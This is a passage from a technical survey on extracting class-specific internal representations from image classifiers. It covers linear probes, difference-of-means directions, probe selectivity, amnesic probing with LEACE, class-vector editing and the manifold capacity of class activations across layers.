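# Extracting class-specific internal representations from deep neural networks

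## What a classifier holds inside, and what counts as a representation of a class

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, assigns each photograph one of 1,000 names, such as "zebra". It computes that name from the pixels through many layers of unlabelled intermediate numbers. Methods for extracting class-specific representations search those layers for whatever belongs to a single class. A good result would let an engineer check, for instance, whether the output "zebra" depends on the animal's stripes or on the savannah grass behind it. However, a method can return a clear-looking result that plays no part in how the network reaches its answer. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, but some of the theory was developed for language models and does not necessarily apply to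 image classifiers.

### From pixels to logits

The simplest design is the feedforward network, which Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, define as an alternation of two steps. An affine map multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and adds a bias, and then an activation function acts on each coordinate separately:

$$h_\ell = \sigma(W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell)$$

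Each coordinate of $h_\ell$ is a unit, and its value for a given input is its activation. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

After the last hidden layer, whose activations we can call $h$, the network holds one weight vector $w_c$ and one bias $b_c$ for every class $c$. Together they give the class its score, or logit:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities. In ResNet-50, a much-studied image classifier, the last hidden layer has 2,048 units, so computing the zebra logit from that layer takes 2,048 weights and one bias.

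The vector $w_{\text{zebra}}$ is an incomplete representation of zebra. It is exact and takes no extra computation to obtain, but it describes only the last step. The earlier layers, which presumably detect the stripes, have no $w_c$.

Image classifiers extend this scheme in two main ways. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map, with one number per location. A unit in such a network means a filter together with its whole map. The network usually averages each map into a single number before the final layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and carries one vector, or token, per patch through all its layers. An extra class token gathers information from the patches through attention, an operation that mixes tokens. The final weights usually multiply only the class token.

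"The activations for this image" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify where in the network they are taken. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) uses one vector per image, either the averaged feature maps or the class token. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses individual map locations and individual tokens, so each image has many vectors.

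### The forms a class representation can take

*FICNN* (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023) divides interpretation methods for convolutional networks into class-specific ones, which look for the features of each class, and class-agnostic ones, which describe what the network has learned across the whole dataset. The class-specific methods it surveys return very different things.

One method runs a sparse regression over the feature maps of every layer and keeps a set of units relevant to the class. Another trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of chosen images from those of random ones, and returns a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units. When the label is the class itself, this is a linear probe. A third factorises the feature maps of one class's images into a small dictionary of recurring patterns, or concepts. For zebra, these might be stripes, muzzle and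 grass. Sparse autoencoders, a more recent tool, learn one large dictionary for all classes together. Another method clusters the activations of image fragments from one class. Yet another learns a gate for every filter and closes the gates on filters that aren't needed for the class. The remaining filters form a circuit, a part of the network that suffices for the behaviour being studied.

A subspace spanned by several directions suits a concept with more than one degree of freedom. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which requires a plane.

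Some of these forms are special cases of others. A unit is a direction that lies along a coordinate axis, and a direction spans a one-dimensional subspace. A search over subspaces can therefore in principle find a single unit that represents zebras, if one exists, but a search over single units cannot find a two-dimensional subspace that does.

### Why "find the zebra neuron" is a poor plan

Single units are a reasonable place to look for representations. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted how many distinct visual concepts matched some unit among the 256 in a late layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, here trained to recognise scenes. When they rotated the layer's activations at random and counted again, the number of matched concepts fell by 80 percent. The rotated layer contained the same information, since a later layer could undo the rotation,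 so training had aligned some concepts with individual units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) attribute such alignment to activation functions like ReLU, which act on each unit separately and so treat the directions of single units differently from other directions.

Many units, however, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, described in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). Images synthesised to excite it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a subtle property that cats and cars share. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) reports a ResNet-50 unit that responds to lipstick and boars, along with others that respond fairly cleanly to lines or to coral. Polysemantic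 units tend to mix only a few things. In the late layer examined in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), most of the units that could be split had two or three clusters of image patches. Newer models also have polysemantic units; Bağcı and colleagues find them in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels.

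*Linking in Style* (2024) reports an experiment on ResNet-50 that perturbed each of the 2,048 units in turn and recorded how the class probabilities changed. Some units mattered to only one class, and a few mattered to several. Some classes, such as Border Collie, did not depend noticeably on any single unit, even though the network recognises them.

The leading explanation for why training produces this muddle is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A feature, in this literature, is roughly a property of the input that the network encodes. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with colours in a layer of two units. Red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1) and purple is (1, 1), so the two units store three features. A purple object then produces the same activations as a red one next to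 a blue one, but this ambiguity matters little if red and blue seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in small networks trained on artificial data. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features because, although a space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Features in nearly perpendicular directions interfere slightly with one another, and ReLU can filter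 out some of this interference.

Olah and colleagues saw what looks like the same process in a real classifier, InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car detector, which combines windows above with wheels below. The next layer has no clean car unit and spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about large networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that polysemantic units do not prove it, because they can arise even when a layer has enough units to give every feature its own. Comparing the number of units with the number of classes does not settle the question either. ResNet-50 has twice as many final units as classes, enough to give each class its own, but those units also have to represent fur, wheels, water and many other features that classes share.

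If features overlap, the natural thing to look for is a direction. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space, so that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i(x)$ measures how strongly the input $x$ expresses it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which all features work this way, from a weak one, in which some do. The circular representation of the days of the week is evidence against the strong version. The weak version is very hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis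 as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

Lee and colleagues note that the mathematical arguments for linear structure start from the softmax formula and so apply only to the layer just before the logits. For the middle layers there is only experimental evidence, and in vision it is mixed. Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 vision models on changes such as going from two objects to three, shown as dots, raised fingers, spheres or handwritten digits. In every model the change had a consistent direction within any one kind of picture, but that direction carried over to other kinds in only 47 percent of comparisons. In one supervised model, the two-to-three direction learned from dots had an average cosine of 0.50 with the same change in other dots (1 would be perfect alignment) and 0.04 with the change in fingers. Models with stronger directions within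 each kind also tended to share them more across kinds. Still, a zebra direction fitted to photographs need not hold for drawings of zebras.

### Decodable, typical, used

Calling a unit, a direction or some other object the network's representation of zebra can mean at least three things. First, the class may be decodable from the object, meaning that the object's value alone allows a good guess at whether the input is a zebra. Second, the object may be typical of the class, meaning that it is strongly active on most zebras. A class mean, which is the average activation vector over the inputs of one class, picks up this kind of activity. Third, the network may use the object, meaning that changing it while holding everything else fixed changes whether the network classifies the input as a zebra. The usual test of use is ablation, which removes the object's contribution, for example by setting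 it to zero.

A toy layer with four units that separates zebras, horses and buses shows how much these claims can differ. In every class, one photograph in four is brightly lit.

| Unit | On zebras | On horses | On buses | Weights for zebra, horse, bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 2 (3 if bright) | 1 (2 if bright) | 0 (1 if bright) | 2, 1, 0 |
| Light | 0 (1 if bright) | 0 (1 if bright) | 0 (1 if bright) | −2, −1, 0 |
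| Constant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| No-zebra | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

With biases of −2, −0.5 and 0 for the three classes, the layer gets every photograph right.

The no-zebra unit is inactive on zebras and active on everything else, so a probe could use it to identify every zebra without error. But the unit is not typical of zebras, since its average activation on them is zero, and the network makes no use of it, since its outgoing weights are also zero.

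The constant unit has the largest entry in the zebra class mean, so a method that ranked units by their average activation on zebras would put it first. But it carries no information about the class, and removing it lowers all three logits by 3, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Setting the light unit to zero makes the network classify every brightly lit horse as a zebra, because the zebra logit rises from 3 to 5 while the horse logit rises only from 3.5 to 4.5. The animal unit responds to brightness as well as to zebra features, and the light unit's negative weights subtract the brightness out. Yet the light unit looks worthless by either standard, since it is silent on three out of four zebras and active equally often in every class.

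One direction in this layer, the animal unit minus the light unit, does satisfy all three claims, though no single unit matches it. Its value is 2 on every zebra, 1 on every horse and 0 on every bus, and the decision depends only on that value.

In trained networks too, how well a class can be decoded from an activation may not match how much that activation affects the answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, with the counts from one to ten as its classes. They trained linear probes to read the count from individual tokens, and copied tokens from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed to match. In the final layers, probes read the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying those tokens did not change the answer. In the middle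 layers, probes read the count poorly from the same tokens, yet copying them could change the answer. From the middle layers on, probes could read the count accurately from the class token, but that token gained influence over the answer only near the end. The shapes were artificial and the copying experiments covered 20 pairs of images, so the exact layers deserve little weight, but these limits don't easily explain the mismatch between decoding and influence.

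*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes tiny transformers that process nested brackets, a language-like task. The depth of nesting can be decoded from their activations, but deleting the subspace that carries it has almost no effect on performance.

In practice, the activity typical of a class also differs from the activity the network uses to produce its output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares how active the units of a vision transformer are with how much each contributes to the output. The contributions are sparser than the activations, and patterns in the contributions were better targets for intervention than patterns in the activations.

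### What the methods assume about activations

Every method for searching activation space relies on some idea of what it will find there. Four such ideas recur, and *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) stated all of them early on as assumptions about the world that a learning system could exploit. Sparsity means that only a few of the possible factors matter for any one input, so a zebra photograph should activate a handful of concepts and leave the rest at zero. The manifold assumption is that data fill only a thin, possibly curved region with far fewer dimensions than the space around it; for one class, changes in pose, distance and lighting might trace out this region. Under the clustering assumption, different classes occupy separate regions with few data points between them. The hierarchy assumption is that abstract concepts are built from simpler ones, which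 suggests looking for edges in early layers and animals in late ones. These assumptions describe the data, and experiments are needed to establish whether a trained network's activations share any of this structure.

A wrong assumption may not produce a visible error. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed this for sparse autoencoders, whose standard designs make different assumptions. Two common designs can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. Another works only if concepts differ in angle and have the same number of dimensions. On artificial data and real activations that violated these assumptions, the autoencoders missed the concepts that did not fit, and switching to a different design revealed some of them.

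## Reading a class out with linear probes and class averages

A linear probe tests the simplest assumption about a class, that one flat boundary in activation space separates it from everything else. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers because probes can take readings at many points in a network without changing it.

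### Fitting a probe, layer by layer

To build a probe for zebra, an engineer first freezes the trained network, so that fitting the probe cannot alter it. The engineer then runs labelled images through the network, some of zebras and some of anything else, and records one layer's activation vector $h$ for each image. A logistic regression on these vectors estimates the probability that an image shows a zebra:

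$$p(\text{zebra} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Fitting the probe means finding the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ that make the correct labels as probable as possible. This problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The engineer then measures the probe's accuracy on held-out images and repeats the procedure at the next layer. This probe is one-vs-rest: it separates a single class from all the others. Alain and Bengio instead fitted all the classes of a dataset together, with a softmax.

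Held-out images matter because a probe with many weights can memorise the images it was fitted to. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, fitted probes to 10,000 images in a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Accuracy on those images reached 100 percent by layer 18, while accuracy on test images kept rising until layer 30. Accuracy can also mislead for one-vs-rest probes. If one image in a thousand shows a zebra, a probe that always predicts "no zebra" is right 99.9 percent of the time. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists how such imbalance is handled among the choices that affect a probe's accuracy, along with the optimiser, the data split and the penalty on large weights.

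Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on ResNet-50 to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes, after averaging each feature map into one number. The probes' error on validation images was 99 percent at the input, 94 percent after the first block of layers, 77 percent after the eighth and 31 percent after the sixteenth and last, and it fell at almost every step. The layers rearrange the information about the class until a flat boundary can separate the classes. They cannot add information, since each block computes its output from the previous block's output alone. Training requires this separation only at the last hidden layer, but it develops gradually along the whole network.

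A high error in an early layer therefore does not show that the layer lacks information about the class. Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in language models, where a probe with curved boundaries recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear probes.

### Three directions for one class

A fitted probe supplies a direction for zebra, its weight vector $w$. Averaging supplies another. The raw class mean is a poor choice because, as the constant unit in the toy layer showed, it includes activity common to every class. Subtracting the mean of all other images removes that activity and leaves the difference of means:

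$$d = \mu_{\text{zebra}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}$$

The covariance-corrected direction, $\Sigma^{-1} d$, also accounts for noise. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each group, which describes how the units vary together among images with the same label. If both groups follow Gaussian distributions with the same $\Sigma$, no other linear direction separates them better, and logistic regression converges to this direction with enough data. The engineer chooses how heavily to penalize large weights, and a strong penalty turns the probe's direction back towards $d$.

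Hoyt and Owen instead used the direction in which images of one class vary most. This direction suits plotting, but it describes how zebra images differ from one another rather than from horse images.

Two units are enough to show how far the directions can diverge. Suppose the first unit's average is 1 higher on zebras than on other images, while the second unit's average is the same on both, so that $d = (1, 0)$. Within each group both units have a variance of 1, and they share much of their noise, with a covariance of 0.8:

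$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} d = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 \\ -2.22 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second unit gets a weight nearly as large as the first unit's, although its average is the same in both groups. The weight is useful because the second unit measures the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second unit from the first leaves the gap between the groups at 1 but cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.36. If the groups are Gaussian and equally common, the first unit alone classifies 69 percent of images correctly, and the combination classifies 80 percent correctly.

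### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem before interpretability researchers did. They often train linear classifiers on brain recordings to distinguish two mental states, but a large weight does not necessarily mean that the state involves that part of the brain. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn that a surgeon who followed such weights might cut in the wrong place. In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives both equally strong weights.

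Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single filter $w$, the corresponding pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{\operatorname{Var}(w \cdot h)}$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the activations, both groups included. Applied to the weights (2.78, −2.22), the formula returns a multiple of (1, 0), which is the difference of means again. The weights can stand in for the pattern only if the units are uncorrelated. Haufe and colleagues say this hardly ever holds in brain data, and there is little reason to expect it in a network whose features overlap.

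In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found the same divergence inside image classifiers. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and changed the defining body parts of synthetic birds. They found the true direction of each change by comparing the activations of an image with and without the change. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than a linear classifier's weights were, but the weights separated the two sets of images better.

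So the probe's weights are better for detecting zebras, while the difference of means is better for finding which units encode the class or for pushing activations towards it.

A probe's weights are also separate from the network, so the network may cancel the noise in some other way or not at all. Silencing the light unit in the earlier toy layer changed the network's answers because that unit's weight was part of the network.

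### When the probe does the work

A probe is itself trained, so a powerful one may learn to find a class in activations that the network never uses to identify that class. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives this as a reason for keeping probes linear, since a single weighted sum is too simple to solve the task by itself. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoder latents do not consistently outperform linear probes at reading out labels.

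Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the model's representations. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 percent on the real task and 92.8 percent on the control, while a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control. The hidden layer barely improved performance on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising, though even the linear probe memorised a lot.

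Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and it can change which layer looks better. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second layer (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points). The first-layer probe may be more accurate simply because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task's fixed random labels look nothing like language and that the best possible model for the task is one that only memorises. The control is also hard to apply to image classifiers, because photographs do not recur the way words do, so there is no obvious item to assign a random label to.

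Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the length of a message. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, that Bob has only the activations, and that Alice sends the labels in batches. Before each new batch, both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. With $K$ possible labels and $t_1$ examples in the first batch, the message takes

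$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{batch } i+1)$$

bits, where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ batches. A probe that needs many examples predicts badly at first, which lengthens the message. On one ELMo layer, the real and random labels gave similar accuracies, 97.5 and 91.9 percent, but the real labels took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515. On the lowest layer the random labels even gave the higher accuracy, 96.3 against 93.7 percent, and still took the longer message.

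Description length measures how easily a probe can learn a label from the activations, but not whether the network learned that information in training. Alain and Bengio found that a probe's error on handwritten digits fell from 8 to 2 percent after the images passed through layers of random weights. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain why in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* Given enough units, a linear probe can read almost any smooth property of the input from a random layer. An accurate probe may therefore have found one of the main directions along which the activations vary, or just one of the countless properties that can be read from combinations of them.

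Kutluozen and colleagues separate these cases by also predicting the activations from the property. They generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two visual styles and probed DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, for the positions of people and animals. The probe explained 88 percent of the variance in position, compared with 33 percent in an untrained copy, or 66 percent when the penalty on the untrained copy's probe weights was better tuned. In reverse, the positions explained only 18 percent of the variance in DINOv3's activations, compared with 2 percent in the untrained copy's. Probes fitted to one style kept some of their accuracy on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained copy.

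Training had clearly put structure in the activations, but position was far from the main source of their variance. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, the probe explained more of the variance in position (91 percent, up from 86), but position accounted for less of the variance in the activations (17 percent, down from 26).

This evidence concerns positions rather than classes, and a network may still use a feature that accounts for little of the variance. If one image in a thousand shows a zebra, a zebra direction will account for very little of the total variance, even if it is decisive when a zebra appears. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their reverse measure underrates such rare features.

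### Removing what the probe found

Ablation can test whether a network uses what a probe has found. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

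| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

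Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 percent of words correctly. The clearest result came from removing coarse part-of-speech information, which caused a large drop in accuracy that random removal did not. Probes detected the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59 percent expected from guessing, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. BERT may use it only in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was essentially uncorrelated with how much removal reduced BERT's accuracy.

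The result for grammatical relations shows a weakness of the method. Removing any 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions ruins the model, so the drop to 7 percent shows little about grammar.

The two-unit example suggests why repeated probing removes so much. Deleting the probe's direction, (2.78, −2.22), leaves the two group means differing by about (0.39, 0.49). A second probe could still classify 59 percent of images correctly, so the procedure must continue. Deleting the difference of means, (1, 0), would have made the means equal and ended the procedure in one step.

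*LEACE* (2023) proves that this works in general. A constant guess does as well as any linear predictor, under every convex loss (such as that of logistic regression), if and only if every class has the same mean. The "if" part follows from convexity, because a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the classes share a mean, the predictor therefore does no better than always guessing its output at that mean.

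Many edits equalise the means, and LEACE is the smallest, measured by the average squared change to the activations. For one class against the rest it comes down to

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \bar{h})}{w \cdot d}\; d, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} d$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the overall mean. The formula uses both kinds of direction, reading the class with the covariance-corrected weights and subtracting it along the difference of means. In the two-unit example, measuring each unit from its overall mean, the edit replaces the first unit's value with 0.8 times the second's. That keeps the noise they share and removes the class.

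More precise removal makes amnesic probing more reliable. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared repeated probing with LEACE and with mean projection, which removes the direction between the class means. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than repeated probing, so the comparison provided no evidence that the model used the property. This never happened with LEACE or mean projection.

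A class can still be detectable when its mean equals that of the other images. Suppose nine zebras in ten score 1 along some direction and the tenth scores −9, while every other image scores 0. Both groups average 0, yet a threshold at 0.5 picks out 90 percent of the zebras. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about measures that rank inputs by their score. A later layer with ReLU units could apply such a threshold, so a network whose behaviour is unchanged after LEACE may still be using the class. *LEACE* therefore also proposes concept scrubbing, which repeats the erasure at every layer in turn.

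These erasure experiments were done on language models, and they removed properties that the models do not output. In an image classifier, erasing information about the zebra class from the last hidden layer would almost inevitably change the zebra logit. The test is more informative in earlier layers, where the network might not use the information that a probe can detect.

### Class vectors

Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, use class averages to change what a classifier does. They start from an encoder, the part of a network below its final weights, in two versions: one pretrained on general images and one fine-tuned for a particular task. The class vector is the difference between a class's mean activations in the two, taken at the last hidden layer:

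$$\kappa_c = \mu_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} - \mu_c^{\text{pretrained}}$$

To make a classifier forget a class, Kim and Do add $-1.5\,\kappa_c$ to the activations. Subtracting $\kappa_c$ once would return the class mean to its pretrained position, so this edit moves the mean past that position by half the length of $\kappa_c$. They apply the edit only when an input's activations have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the fine-tuned class mean. The method needs no further training. The table gives the accuracy of a vision transformer, averaged over five choices of the class to forget.

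| Task | Target class before (%) | Target class after (%) | Other classes before (%) | Other classes after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Satellite images | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Traffic signs | 99.6 | 0.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Aerial scenes | 99.3 | 28.2 | 96.8 | 94.6 |
| Textures | 73.5 | 13.5 | 82.3 | 78.1 |

Kim and Do built random vectors of the same length into the network's weights. These vectors barely changed accuracy on the target class, but on textures they cut accuracy on the other classes to 51.1 percent. The direction of the edit therefore matters as well as its size.

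The edit worked less well in ResNet-50, where accuracy was still 11.5 percent on the forgotten digit and fell to 84.2 percent on the others. A second version of the method makes the change permanent by training a few of the encoder's weights to reproduce the shift. In ResNet-50, this version reduced accuracy on the forgotten digit to zero and kept it at 99.1 percent on the others.

Kim and Do attribute the small side effects to neural collapse, the tendency of each class's activations to gather around their mean late in training. Their proof assumes that the pretrained class means nearly coincide and that fine-tuning hardly moves the overall mean. But under those assumptions, the class vector is the fine-tuned class mean minus the average over all classes, so the pretrained encoder adds nothing to it.

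The gated edit acts on the last hidden layer, so adding $\lambda \kappa_c$ changes the logit of class $k$ by $\lambda\, w_k \cdot \kappa_c$. The experiments therefore show that the network's final weights respond to this direction, but not how the earlier layers produce it.

Class vectors can also isolate something narrower than a class. Kim and Do subtracted the vector for an object from the vector for the same object in snow to get a direction for snow, then removed that direction from the activations of snowy photographs. This raised one vision transformer's average accuracy on seven classes of objects in snow from 55.2 to 69.7 percent.

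## How the activations of each class change shape from layer to layer

Class means and probes each reduce a class to one vector. But a thousand zebra photographs produce a thousand activation vectors in each layer, and these form a cloud with a centre, a size and a shape. If probe error falls from one layer to the next, the clouds of different classes are becoming easier to separate, but the error doesn't show whether they are shrinking, flattening or moving apart. Researchers in neuroscience and statistical physics have developed measures that distinguish these changes. They call the cloud of one class a manifold, even when it is only a set of separate points. Elsewhere the word usually means a smooth surface, such as the curved one that a single concept can trace in activation space.

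### How many classes a layer can keep apart

In a layer with $N$ units, the activations for each of $P$ classes form a cloud. We can label each class plus or minus with equal probability, with all its images sharing that label, and check whether one flat boundary separates the plus clouds from the minus clouds. As $P$ increases, the probability that such a boundary exists falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and in a large layer the fall is abrupt. In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) call the ratio $P/N$ at which this fall occurs the classification capacity, $\alpha_c$.

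Its limits follow from a classical result: a flat boundary can separate randomly labelled points in $N$ dimensions as long as there are fewer than $2N$ of them. If every image of a class produced the same activations, each class would be one point and the capacity would be 2. At the other extreme, suppose each class has $M$ points that are no closer to one another than to anything else. The boundary then has to deal with $MP$ unrelated points, so it works only while $MP < 2N$. Capacity therefore lies in the range

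$$\frac{2}{M} \le \alpha_c \le 2$$

A class could also fill an unbounded flat sheet of $D$ dimensions, which is a subspace shifted away from the origin. To avoid cutting the sheet, a boundary must run parallel to all $D$ of its directions. Doing this for $P$ classes uses up $PD$ of the layer's dimensions, which leaves $P$ points to separate in the remaining $N - PD$. That works while $P < 2(N - PD)$, so

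$$\alpha_c = \frac{1}{D + 1/2}$$

With $D = 20$ and 4,096 units, the layer can hold $4{,}096/20.5$, or about 200 classes. It could hold 8,192 if each class were a single point.

Real clouds are bounded, so a boundary can pass close to one without running parallel to all its directions. Each cloud contributes at most one anchor point, either one of its own points or a weighted average of several, and the anchor points together determine where the boundary goes. A class's anchor point depends on how the other classes are labelled. For example, the zebra anchor probably lies among the most horse-like zebras when the boundary separates zebras from horses, but it may lie somewhere else when the boundary separates zebras from buses.

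Over many random labellings, the anchor points of a class spread out over its cloud. The radius $R$ measures their total spread relative to the distance between class centres, and the dimension $D$ measures how many directions they spread along. Neither number records everything about the shape. A zebra cloud might have several density peaks, for example, one for each common kind of photograph. But for clouds with many dimensions, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give a formula for capacity that needs only these two:

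$$\alpha_c \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}$$

A radius of 0.8 would raise the limit in the example from 200 classes to about 525. This is still fewer than the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which networks with 4,096 units in their last hidden layer can learn. Such a network only has to tell each class from the rest, which is easier than separating any arbitrary half of the classes from the other half.

### What training does to the clouds

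Cohen and colleagues measured these quantities in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, using 50 classes at a time. For the highest-scoring tenth of each class's images in AlexNet, the average dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last hidden layer, and the average radius fell from above 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8. The formula above then gives capacities of roughly 0.019 and 0.13. The first is close to the capacity for 100 unrelated points per class ($2/M = 0.02$), so at the pixels the photographs of one class are hardly more alike than a random selection.

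Dimension rose in some intermediate layers before it fell, and capacity increased mostly near the end of the network. The improvement in geometry depended on both training and the real classes. It was barely present in an untrained AlexNet, and it disappeared in the trained network when Cohen and colleagues shuffled the images among the classes.

To find out which change raised capacity most, Cohen and colleagues replaced each class's cloud of activations with a ball. When the balls had the layer's true dimension but kept the radius measured at the pixels, they had 90 percent of the real capacity in early layers and 55 percent in the last ones. Using the true radius with the pixel dimension raised capacity only a little. Training also made the centres of different classes less correlated, which raised capacity further.

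In these experiments, Cohen and colleagues altered the clouds and recalculated capacity, but did not feed the altered activations back into the network. Like probe accuracy, capacity describes what a newly fitted boundary could separate. The results explain why the classes become decodable, but do not show which parts of the geometry the network relies on.

In language models, capacity can rise even for labels that the network never outputs. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) applies the same analysis to BERT. At positions where BERT had to fill in a missing word, capacity for words rose through the layers, as it does for classes in image networks. It rose about as much for parts of speech, although BERT only had to predict the word. At positions where the input already identified the word, capacity for words was highest at the start and fell as the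 layers mixed in context.

### When compression goes too far

Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024) developed the theory further in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, whose opening words supply the framework's name, GLUE. It starts from a slightly different experiment. Project a layer's activations onto fewer and fewer randomly chosen dimensions until a flat boundary can separate the classes only half the time. The number of dimensions at that point is

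$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}$$

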